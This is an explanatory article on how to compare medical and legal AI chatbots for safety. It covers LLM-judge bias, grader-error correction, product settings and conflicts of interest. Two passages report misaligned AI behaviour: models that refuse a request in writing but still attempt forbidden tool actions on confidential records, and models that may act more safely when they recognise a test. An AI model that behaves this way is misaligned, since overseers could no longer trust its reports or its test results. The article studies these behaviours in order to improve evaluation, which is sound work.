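Kara and Işık suggest using checklists of expected content or classifications of errors instead of hiring more surgeons, which would be expensive. For the question about wound discharge, a checklist could have separate items for fever, spreading redness and contacting the surgical team. Harder questions would also help.

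### What graders know about the user

The same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues) gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat a little less may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

The team asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium or high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3, a language model, scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without any profile and once for each user.

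Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"), but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For users with low vulnerability, the scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. The ranking of the three models hardly changed, with GPT-5 first or joint first and Claude last in every condition. A hospital that ignored users' circumstances might therefore have chosen the same model but overestimated how safe it was for its most vulnerable patients.

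In a second experiment, the team added one, three or five facts about the user to the question, so that the chatbot could adapt its advice. They ordered the facts either by how relevant professionals considered them to safety or by how likely ordinary users said they would be to mention them. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4, and the order made no significant difference. Scores given with and without the profile still differed by about one point.

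The size of these effects is uncertain because the team did not check o3's scores against human experts' scores. A language model that reads a list of hardships may mark down any answer, even a suitable one. Still, the anorexia example shows why graders need this information. A medical comparison could give doctors a short patient profile with each question, using the same profile for every model.

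### Language models as graders

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the answers of other models. Researchers give it the question, the answer and grading instructions, often a rubric. They use LLM judges mainly because they cost less than human graders. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has 5,000 cases and 48,562 separate criteria, far more than a few doctors could apply to every new model.

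Changing the judge can change the ranking. In *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, Sarvari and Al-fagih had models suggest diagnoses for 1,000 hospital admissions. An LLM judge then decided which recorded diagnoses could be inferred from the patient's data and how many of those the model had found. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, GPT-4o found 99.3% to 99.5% of the inferable diagnoses and o3-mini found 98.7%. With GPT-4.1 as judge, GPT-4o found 93.0% and o3-mini 96.6%. GPT-4.1 also counted fewer diagnoses as inferable, so the two judges' scores are based on partly different sets of diagnoses.

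Judges may also favour their own answers, which researchers call self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that this bias shifted HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of five language models, while Llama and Claude judges did not favour themselves. Criteria about emergency referrals and criteria that deduct points for faults, both important for safety, were among the most vulnerable to this bias. Because the panel consisted of language models, these figures do not show how far GPT-5's scores were from doctors' scores.

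A judge may score its own family's answers highly because it is biased or because those answers are better. To separate these explanations, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same family's answers to general questions, using four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Qwen's judge had seemed especially biased on a simpler measure, but much of that was because Qwen's answers were stronger.

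The evidence on which model families favour their own answers is inconsistent. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families after adjusting for answer quality, and that Llama judges did not. The bias seems to depend on the model version and the task, so one study's result for a judge may not hold in another. *UDA* (2025) compared several judges on one dataset and found that they ranged from underrating their own answers by 38% to overrating them by 90%.

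According to *UDA*, large models tend to favour their own answers even when the answers are anonymous. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier work in which models could recognise their own writing, and those that recognised it better also favoured it more. The simplest precaution is to avoid judges from any company whose models are being compared.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that an answer's position, length and emotional tone can also affect an LLM judge's verdict. In Awuni and colleagues' test, swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, and in 78.8% when Gemma was the judge. A judge that had a steady preference but sometimes picked at random would change its verdict at most half the time, so the order mostly determined Gemma's verdicts. Researchers can run each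 comparison in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but that also discards any real difference between the two answers.

### What a panel of judges repairs

A panel of judges from several model families can reduce self-preference, because the other judges can outvote the one that favours itself. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias without eliminating it. Awuni and colleagues found that replacing a balanced panel with one that shared a family with only one of the two competing models changed 18.5% of results.

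Panels do much less about mistakes that the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The judges often made the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The number of independent votes they were worth was

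9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

Analysts use the same adjustment for clustered cases. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. The figures may differ for medical grading, but models trained on similar text could easily share a misconception about a drug. Doctors should therefore check some of the answers a panel unanimously passes.

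### Correcting for grader error

Grader error can shrink a real difference between models. If p is the true unsafe-response rate, the rate that graders report is

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Graders with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity catch 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. If a model's answers are unsafe 2% of the time, these graders will flag 6.5% of them (1.6% correctly and 4.9% wrongly). If the answers are unsafe 4% of the time, they will flag 8.0% (3.2% correctly and 4.8% wrongly). The second model gives unsafe answers twice as often, but the reported rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points. About three-quarters of the first model's flagged answers are false alarms.

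The smaller difference is also harder to detect. By the formula for an unpaired study with 80% power, distinguishing 2% from 4% takes about 1,140 cases per model with perfect grading, but about 4,700 with these graders. A majority vote of three such graders would give measured rates of 2.5% and 4.3% if their mistakes were independent, so improving the grading may cost less than adding cases.

Researchers can also work backwards to the true rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

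p = (q + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first model this gives (0.065 − 0.05)/0.75 = 2%. To use the formula, a team needs a calibration set, a group of answers that have both ordinary grades and more trustworthy ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the method to LLM judges, using human grades for calibration. Its confidence intervals include uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test.

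When harms are rare, small changes in specificity greatly change the corrected rate. If the graders report 6.5% and their specificity is 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate is 3.3%. If their specificity is 93%, the corrected rate is −0.7%, which is impossible. Estimating a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 safe answers with trustworthy grades. Where experts disagree as much as the lumbar fusion surgeons did, it may be hard to tell which grades to trust.

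Graders may also be more accurate for one model than for another. Suppose models A and B both give unsafe answers 3% of the time, and graders have 80% sensitivity for both but 95% specificity for A and 97% for B, perhaps because B's style is more reassuring. The graders will rate 7.3% of A's answers and 5.3% of B's as unsafe. If the researchers correct both rates using A's specificity, A's becomes 3.0% and B's becomes 0.4%. B then looks more than seven times safer, although the models are equally safe.

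*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a severe case in which two LLM judges reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared calibration data made the error worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result would have looked statistically significant. When Fiedler calibrated each model separately with the same formula, the intervals were too wide to be useful.

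The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for one judge's grading of Gemma, so any error is greatly magnified. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human grades for each model and uses the judge's grades only as far as they improve the estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or its accuracy differs between models.

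## Which product, version and settings were tested

A safety result applies only to the product tested, with the settings used, on the dates of the test, even if every answer was graded perfectly. Developers often change a product without renaming it, so a hospital that buys the same chatbot six months after the test may get different answers.

### What changes while the name stays the same

Most products send the model instructions that users never see, and these can change which model looks safer. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models on tasks involving confidential records. When the hidden instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden actions in 73% of runs and Grok 4.1 Fast in 57%. When the instructions encouraged the model to gather data freely, Grok avoided forbidden actions in 24% of runs and GPT-5.2 in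 16%.

Many products also search a collection of documents and pass the results to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, combined two search methods with four models and asked the resulting systems 317 legal questions. The table gives the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

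| Body of law | Search method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | Keyword | 30.9% | 20.1% |
| EU data protection | By meaning | 20.1% | 36.2% |
| National civil code | Keyword | 15.5% | 8.3% |
| National civil code | By meaning | 9.5% | 22.0% |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 with keyword search but worse with search by meaning. The ranking reversed this way for both bodies of law, although chance could explain one of the smaller gaps. It also reversed for the share of individual claims that were unsupported or contradicted, so GPT-5's longer answers do not explain the reversal. The paper's narrower measure, which counts only contradicted claims, is hard to interpret because several of its values are higher than those of the broader measure, which should be impossible by definition.

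In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, a filter that blocked forbidden actions and removed personal details reduced leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden actions about as often with the filter as without it, so testing the models alone would not have shown the benefit.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, also matters. At temperature T, the model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the next word has a 90% chance of being "safe" and a 10% chance of being "unsafe". At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "unsafe" falls to 1.2%, and at 2 it rises to 25%.

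Researchers can often set the temperature when they send questions directly to the model through an API (a programming interface). On a public website, the operator usually sets the temperature and may add its own instructions and search. Vendors can also update any of these parts without notice.

### Identical settings or the finished product

Some researchers give every model the same instructions and temperature through an API, with search turned off. This makes the test easier to repeat and differences in results easier to attribute to the models, so it suits a team that plans to build its own product. But the combination tested may not match any product in use, and the same instructions may suit some models better than others, as with GPT-5.2 and Grok.

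Other researchers test each product as people use it. Their results apply more directly to buyers, but the researchers cannot easily tell whether the model, the search or the instructions caused a difference. A hospital choosing between finished products should still prefer this kind of test, since the whole product will affect its patients. The hospital can keep other conditions the same by asking each product the same questions in the same week, with each question in a new conversation.

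Results are harder to interpret when a study tests some products through their websites and others through an API. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) pasted questions into the websites of legal research tools but sent them to GPT-4 through an API. To make GPT-4's answers comparable with those of the legal tools, they told it to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". GPT-4 made more errors than the legal tools, but the instruction not to hedge may have discouraged it from expressing uncertainty.

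### The Stanford comparison of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues ran their tests in 2024. The products have since changed, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how a company's control over access can affect a comparison.

The first version of the study compared LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI with Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only guides, templates and articles about legal practice. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, its closer equivalent to Lexis+ AI. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, argued that the refusals illustrated the field's lack of transparency. After the results came out, a company spokesperson told Law360, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*,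 that AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". The company then gave the team access, and the team added the product to a revised version of the study.

The team publicly registered its 202 questions before testing. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Incomplete answers included refusals and correct claims without citations.

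| Product | Dates tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 22 March to 22 April | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 22 March to 22 April | 20% | 62% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 23 to 27 May | 42% | 25% | 33% |

In the first version of Stanford's study, the two companies' products hallucinated about equally often. In the revision, Westlaw's rate was nearly twice that of Lexis+ AI. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) highlighted this difference. Ask Practical Law AI's low rate was also misleading, because the tool left most questions without a complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

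Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, so Westlaw had more opportunities for error. If errors occurred independently and at the same rate per word, the extra length would raise a 17% hallucination rate to about 26%. Length may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and did not intend their figures as estimates of the hallucination rate in ordinary legal work.

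### Newer tests of legal tools

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked three tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored about 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the legal provisions in the reference answers, while Lexis's found 29%. But only half of Westlaw's "yes" answers were right, compared with 69% of Lexis's. A lawyer worried about missing a legal duty might reasonably prefer Westlaw's tool, despite its lower accuracy.

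The third tool, STARA, scored 83%, but some of the researchers had helped to build it. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, while Lexis's accepted 5,000, so the team had to shorten the background information for Westlaw. The team then found gaps in the reference answers, which government lawyers had compiled, and corrected STARA's score to 92%. It did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so a fair comparison uses the uncorrected figures. Westlaw's tool was a different product from the one in the Stanford study, so the results do not show whether Westlaw improved.

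Vendors can also decline to take part. In a study by the evaluation company Vals AI, three legal products and ChatGPT answered 210 research questions with 79% to 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for lawyers. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not participate and that a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication. A law firm therefore could not use the study to determine whether the largest vendors' products were better or worse than the ones tested. Nor could it rank the four tested products by accuracy, because each score has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

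### Refusing in words but acting anyway

Most comparison studies grade only what a model writes. A model that can use software tools may carry out a forbidden action and then refuse the request in its reply.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether models would try to use tools in forbidden ways in six areas, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Each area had simulated tools, invented personal data, seven scenarios with a forbidden request and two with a legitimate one. Some of the forbidden requests used tricks meant to get round safety training. The team varied the hidden instructions, the wording and the monitoring, and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 17,420 usable runs in February 2026. They used fixed rules, not an LLM judge, to identify forbidden attempts.

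Even when the instructions stressed safety, the models refused in writing but attempted the forbidden action in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with forbidden requests under those instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden action in 211 (79%) of the 266 runs in which it gave a safe written refusal, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some runs the model may have attempted the action first and refused afterward, but by then it could already have retrieved the records.

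The next table shows how often each model attempted no forbidden action.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Safety instructions | Instructions encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Claude's lead came mainly from using tools less often. Under neutral instructions, it used no tools in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs where a model used at least one tool, each of the six models avoided forbidden actions only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's surprising improvement in the last column also came largely from using fewer tools. A hospital that needs a model to retrieve records should therefore measure how often the model completes legitimate tasks as well as how often it attempts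 forbidden ones.

### Consistency is separate from accuracy

Two equally accurate products can differ in consistency, which is how far a product behaves the same way when given the same task again. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks five times and are right 70% of the time. Agent X succeeds on the same 70 tasks every time and fails the other 30. Agent Y has a 70% chance of success on every attempt, so on average it gets only about 17 tasks right all five times (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). A hospital could predict which tasks X would fail, but it would have to check all of Y's work.

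Researchers at Princeton University ran each task five times in their study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their twelve measures covered consistency and three other properties:

- robustness, or how well an agent copes with reworded requests and software faults;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its success;
- safety, or how often it breaks set rules and how serious the consequences are.

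Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with software faults but failed when the researchers reworded a request. Mistakes in the answer key made some agents look overconfident, and nearly all the predictability scores improved when the researchers used only verified tasks. So a buyer cannot assume that a more accurate model will be more reliable, and needs a correct answer key to measure reliability.

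### Models that recognise a test

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. If a model behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test, the results will understate how often it gives unsafe answers in real use. Suppose model A gives unsafe answers 4% of the time in both settings, while model B does so 2% of the time in tests and 6% in real use. A study would rank B as safer, and adding more test cases would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

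Researchers cannot assume that recognising a test lowers every model's rate equally, so recognition could change the models' ranking. They can make tests harder to recognise by using real queries in the users' own words, and then compare the results with a graded sample of answers from actual use. Silent monitoring made no detectable difference to the models' behaviour in Cartagena and Teixeira's study, but the scenarios were artificial with or without monitoring, so the models may still have recognised them as tests.

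### Are the results obsolete when published?

The physician Vinay Prasad argues in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT* (2026) that academic medicine is too slow to study these products. His example is a *Nature Medicine* comparison that appeared in June 2026 but tested products in autumn 2025 and, most recently, in February 2026. He considers it already obsolete.

The objection is sound if a buyer wants to know which current product is safest. Old figures can also circulate for years. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* still cited the Stanford rates of 17% to 33%, more than two years after the tests. But a newer version is not necessarily safer. The same paper cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models, in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. A new version's safety is therefore unknown until someone tests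 it.

A study's cases and method can remain useful after its ranking is out of date. Magesh and colleagues published their grading criteria and kept a random half of their questions and results private for future tests. They also recorded why the products failed. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, and failure to find the right sources contributed to 47% of Lexis's. Researchers can check whether later versions still have these weaknesses.

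Reruns can be quick when grading is automatic. Cartagena and Teixeira collected all their data in two days for about $120 in API fees. Medical answers take longer because doctors have to grade them, but the team can reuse the cases and rubric. A rerun should also include new cases, because vendors receive the old questions when researchers type them into their websites. Mixing some stored answers from the old version with the new ones would show whether the graders have become stricter.

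### When to test again and what to record

A hospital should test a product again after any of these changes:

- a new model or model version;
- new hidden instructions, filters or temperature;
- a different search method or document collection;
- access to new tools or records;
- a new interface, or new limits on the length of questions or answers;
- use with a new group of patients, in another language or for a different task.

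How much to retest can depend on what changed. A new model calls for the full comparison, while a new filter might need only the cases it could affect and a random sample of the rest. To catch unannounced updates, the hospital could run the same 50 cases every week. Staff would notice if the product's unsafe-response rate on such cases rose from 2% to 20%, because the expected number of unsafe answers would rise from 1 to 10, but they would probably miss a rise from 2% to 4%.

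For others to interpret or repeat a comparison, the report should record:

- each product's name, subscription level and exact model version, if the vendor discloses it;
- the first and last test dates for each product;
- whether the team used a website or an API, and who provided access;
- the full instructions, or a statement that the vendor kept them secret;
- the search, filter, temperature and tool settings;
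- any limits on input, and how the team shortened questions to fit;
- whether each question started a new conversation, and how many times the team asked it;
- every answer, with the sources retrieved and the actions attempted;
- refused requests for access, and any changes noticed during testing.

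## Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or institutional stake that could influence how researchers design, run or report a study. Even a complete record of products, versions and settings does not show who stood to gain from the result. A conflict need not involve dishonesty. Most choices in a comparison, such as the mix of cases and the severity weights, have several defensible answers, and people with a stake may choose the one that suits them without noticing.

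### Where an interest can act

Sponsors of drug studies can influence the outcome from the moment they frame the question, according to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017). In an AI comparison, one of the earliest choices is which rivals and which versions to include. A company might test its newest paid product against a rival's free one, or switch off the rival's search tool.

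Whoever supplies the test cases also has considerable influence over the result. Suppose two products each give unsafe answers to 10 of 200 cases. The maker of one then removes five cases (2.5% of the total) as "unclear", all of which only its own product had failed. That product's unsafe-response rate falls from 5.0% to 2.6% while its rival's rises to 5.1%, so it now looks about twice as safe.

Whoever writes the rubric decides which qualities earn points, and a company whose product cites many papers may sincerely believe that citations should earn a lot of points. Graders who don't know which model wrote an answer usually still know who is paying them, and may hope to be hired again. During the analysis, a team can try several ways of excluding data and keep the one that gives the most flattering result. A company can also run a comparison privately and publish it only if its product wins.

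Interests can also affect how companies advertise an independent study. No vendor wrote NOHARM, the Stanford and Harvard benchmark of harm in medical advice, but vendors chose what to quote from it. OpenEvidence makes a medical search tool that is free to American clinicians. In a July 2026 press release, OpenEvidence (2026) wrote that the benchmark results had not gone through peer review and "should be taken with a grain of salt". The same release promoted the study's finding that physicians who could use any tool chose OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots combined in 19.8%. That figure measures popularity and is weak evidence of safety. By September the company was advertising its own new model's NOHARM score.

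Eight days after OpenEvidence's release, the rival vendor AMBOSS announced in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that it had placed first on the benchmark. For an earlier version of the study, AMBOSS disclosed that it had not funded the work and that its staff had no part in the design or analysis. This disclosure is useful, but a vendor would probably not have issued a press release about a lower ranking.

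### Six kinds of stake

A sponsor that funds a study has influence over it and over whether the researchers get another grant. Anyone who holds equity in a company gains if a good result raises the company's value. Consulting fees go to individuals, such as a doctor who advises a vendor, and may not appear in the study's list of funders.

An evaluator who owns a competing product benefits when the tested product does badly. For example, some of the researchers who compared legal tools on unemployment insurance law had helped build the tool that performed best. Critics can also allege a conflict to discredit an unfavourable result, so allegations need checking too. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* reports that OpenEvidence accused the researchers behind an unfavourable study of having an "obvious" conflict.

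Customers have a stake because a bad result would make their purchase look like a mistake. They may also be suppliers. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* describes a 2026 agreement for the cancer centre to give OpenEvidence its database of tumour genetics and build OpenEvidence into its records system. If the centre's doctors later compared OpenEvidence with other tools, readers would need to know about both parts of the agreement, even if no money went to the study.

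Governments have a national interest in the success of their own country's companies. This can affect which models they test and what they test them on, even if nobody running the tests owns shares in those companies.

### The record in medicine

Researchers have studied the effect of sponsorship in medicine for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The results are risk ratios, so a ratio of 1.27 means that favourable results were 1.27 times as common in sponsored studies.

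| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would imply that about 64% of sponsored studies did. The figure for harms is the most relevant to a safety comparison, but it is very uncertain. Its interval ranges from sponsored studies reporting favourable results on harms a third less often than other studies to reporting them almost three times as often.

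The usual quality checks did not explain the pattern. Sponsored studies did no worse on random assignment, loss of participants or selective reporting of outcomes, and they did better on blinding. Lundh and colleagues concluded that these checks miss an industry bias. Another possible explanation is that companies pay for trials they expect to favor their products. In either case, confirming that a vendor's study used blinded graders and a random order does not rule out an effect of sponsorship. The last row of the table also gives buyers a reason to read a study's counts before its conclusion.

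Trials that compare two companies' drugs are the closest match to a comparison of AI models. Heres and colleagues examined 42 reports of such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006). Companies had sponsored 33 of the trials, and in 90% of those the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs could therefore reach opposite conclusions when they had different sponsors.

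Heres and colleagues looked for possible sources of bias in drug trials, including the doses and how quickly doctors raised them, the choice of patients, the statistics, the wording of results and the repeated publication of the same trial. Most of these have a counterpart in comparisons of AI models. For example, testing a rival chatbot without its search tool is like giving a rival drug at a poor dose.

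The effect probably runs in the same direction for AI comparisons, but its size may differ, and nobody has produced a comparable figure. Selective publication could be worse for AI because a vendor can rerun a test overnight and discard the result, which is much harder with a registered drug trial. But an outsider can repeat many AI tests for a few hundred dollars, which makes a false claim easier to expose.

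### How much to discount an interested result

A conflict of interest makes a result weaker evidence, and a buyer can estimate by how much. Suppose the buyer thinks products A and B are equally likely to be the safer one, and a disinterested study picks the safer product 80% of the time. If the study favours A, the probability that A is safer rises from 50% to 80%.

Now suppose that A's maker runs the study. Its studies favour A 90% of the time when A is safer and 45% of the time when B is. Overall they favour A 1.35 times as often as a disinterested study would, which is close to Cochrane's ratio for conclusions. If this study favours A, the probability that A is safer is

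0.90/(0.90 + 0.45) = 67%

If a study by the maker of model A finds A safer than a competitor, the result is still evidence for A, but weaker evidence than the same result from an independent study. It would be worthless only if the maker's studies were just as likely to favour A whichever model was safer, as might happen if the company never published studies in which A did worse.

If the maker's own study favours B, the probability that B is safer is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.10), or 85%. That is slightly stronger evidence than the same result from a disinterested team, because the result goes against the maker's interest.

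A sponsor's interest in a result does not make the result wrong, as the antipsychotic trials illustrate. A later analysis pooled 78 head-to-head studies of these drugs and found olanzapine more effective than risperidone and quetiapine. The finding changed little after the analysts adjusted for industry sponsorship. Olanzapine's maker had a strong interest in claiming that its drug relieved symptoms better than these two, and the analysis supported that claim.

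### HealthBench and the company that wrote it

OpenAI sells the models that it ranks on HealthBench, its own benchmark of medical conversations. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe in *HealthBench* how the company built it. Some of the 5,000 conversations came from people trying to provoke bad answers, and a language model generated others. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote criteria for what a good reply to each conversation should contain or avoid. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. The score for one conversation is

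points earned/total positive points available

Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking when the symptoms began, and −5 for recommending a particular drug. A reply that tells the user to call an ambulance but also recommends the drug scores (7 − 5)/10, or 20%. A reply that only asks when the symptoms began scores higher, at 30%. A model's overall score is the average across conversations.

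When OpenAI released the benchmark in May 2025, its o3 model came first with 60%. Grok 3 scored 54%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35%. OpenAI had chosen the subjects and format, recruited the physicians and supplied the judge, and it knew the criteria while developing later models. Even without training on the questions, a developer whose idea of a good answer matches the rubric is likely to do well. For example, more than a third of the criteria concern completeness, which favors models that write long replies. The choice of judge also matters, because Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference on this benchmark.

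Several facts weigh against this concern. OpenAI published the conversations, criteria and grading code, so anyone can regrade the answers with another judge. GPT-4.1, the judge OpenAI used, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 32%, below all three rivals named above, so the benchmark does not favour every OpenAI model.

HealthBench is therefore reasonable evidence that one OpenAI model gives better medical answers than another, since OpenAI has less reason to favor either. It is weaker evidence that an OpenAI model beats a competitor's by a few points. A team that wanted to test the ranking could have doctors with no link to OpenAI write new criteria for a random sample of the conversations before seeing any answers. It could then have the answers graded by a judge model from a company that has no model in the comparison.

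### OpenEvidence's scores for its own model

In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced a new family of models and published scores for the most advanced, Darwin. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly in the company's test on MedQA, a public collection of medical exam questions. Based on their percentage scores, the rivals got very few questions wrong. Because Darwin made no errors, the p-values from McNemar's exact test depend only on how many questions each rival got wrong.

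| Model | Score | Wrong answers | p-value against Darwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence Darwin | 100% | 0 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.7% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 5 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 6 | 0.031 |

With Holm's correction for three comparisons, the smallest p-value becomes 0.094, so the test does not establish that Darwin is better than any of the other three models. All four models score so close to the maximum that MedQA can no longer distinguish them. The usual English test set has 1,273 questions, and a reader would also need to know how the company arrived at 660.

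A perfect score depends on the answer key as well as the model. OpenEvidence claimed 100% on the United States medical licensing exam in 2025, but disputed one of the official answers in the same announcement. The 97% it quoted for a competitor came from its own evaluation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*.

Fierce Healthcare reports that Darwin also led on three harder benchmarks, scoring 72.8% on MedXpertQA, 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM. Harder benchmarks leave more room for real differences between models to show. But NOHARM has only 100 cases and HealthBench awards partial credit, so readers would need the results for each case to work out how many questions a lead on either represents. If outside researchers got the same scores, the HealthBench result would suggest that writing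 a benchmark doesn't guarantee OpenAI first place on it.

The choice of which version to test matters more to a hospital than any of these gaps. Darwin is a research preview that only selected partners can use. Most clinicians get Osler, a faster model that answers in under five seconds, and Darwin's scores do not apply to it. OpenEvidence fairly cautions that the benchmarks test models working without a doctor.

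### Mayo Clinic's five cases

The Italian newspaper Avvenire reported a different conflict in *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence, l’app usata dai due terzi dei medici* (2026): Mayo Clinic, an investor in OpenEvidence, praised the tool's accuracy on the basis of five cases.

Both parts of the report are correct. Mayo Clinic lists OpenEvidence as a member of its accelerator, a 20-week programme for health technology start-ups, and says its Platform division holds equity in the participating companies. *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence*, a case report on a patient with cerebral microhaemorrhages, confirms that the Mayo study covered five cases.

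In that study, Hurt and colleagues had four physicians rate OpenEvidence's answers about common chronic conditions on a scale from 0 to 4. The tool gave accurate recommendations in all five cases and scored 3.55 for clarity. It scored only 1.95 for its effect on the physicians' decisions, because it mostly confirmed what they had already planned. Avvenire does not mention this less flattering result. With no failures in five cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%. The study did not test a rival product, so it cannot show that OpenEvidence is safer than anything else.

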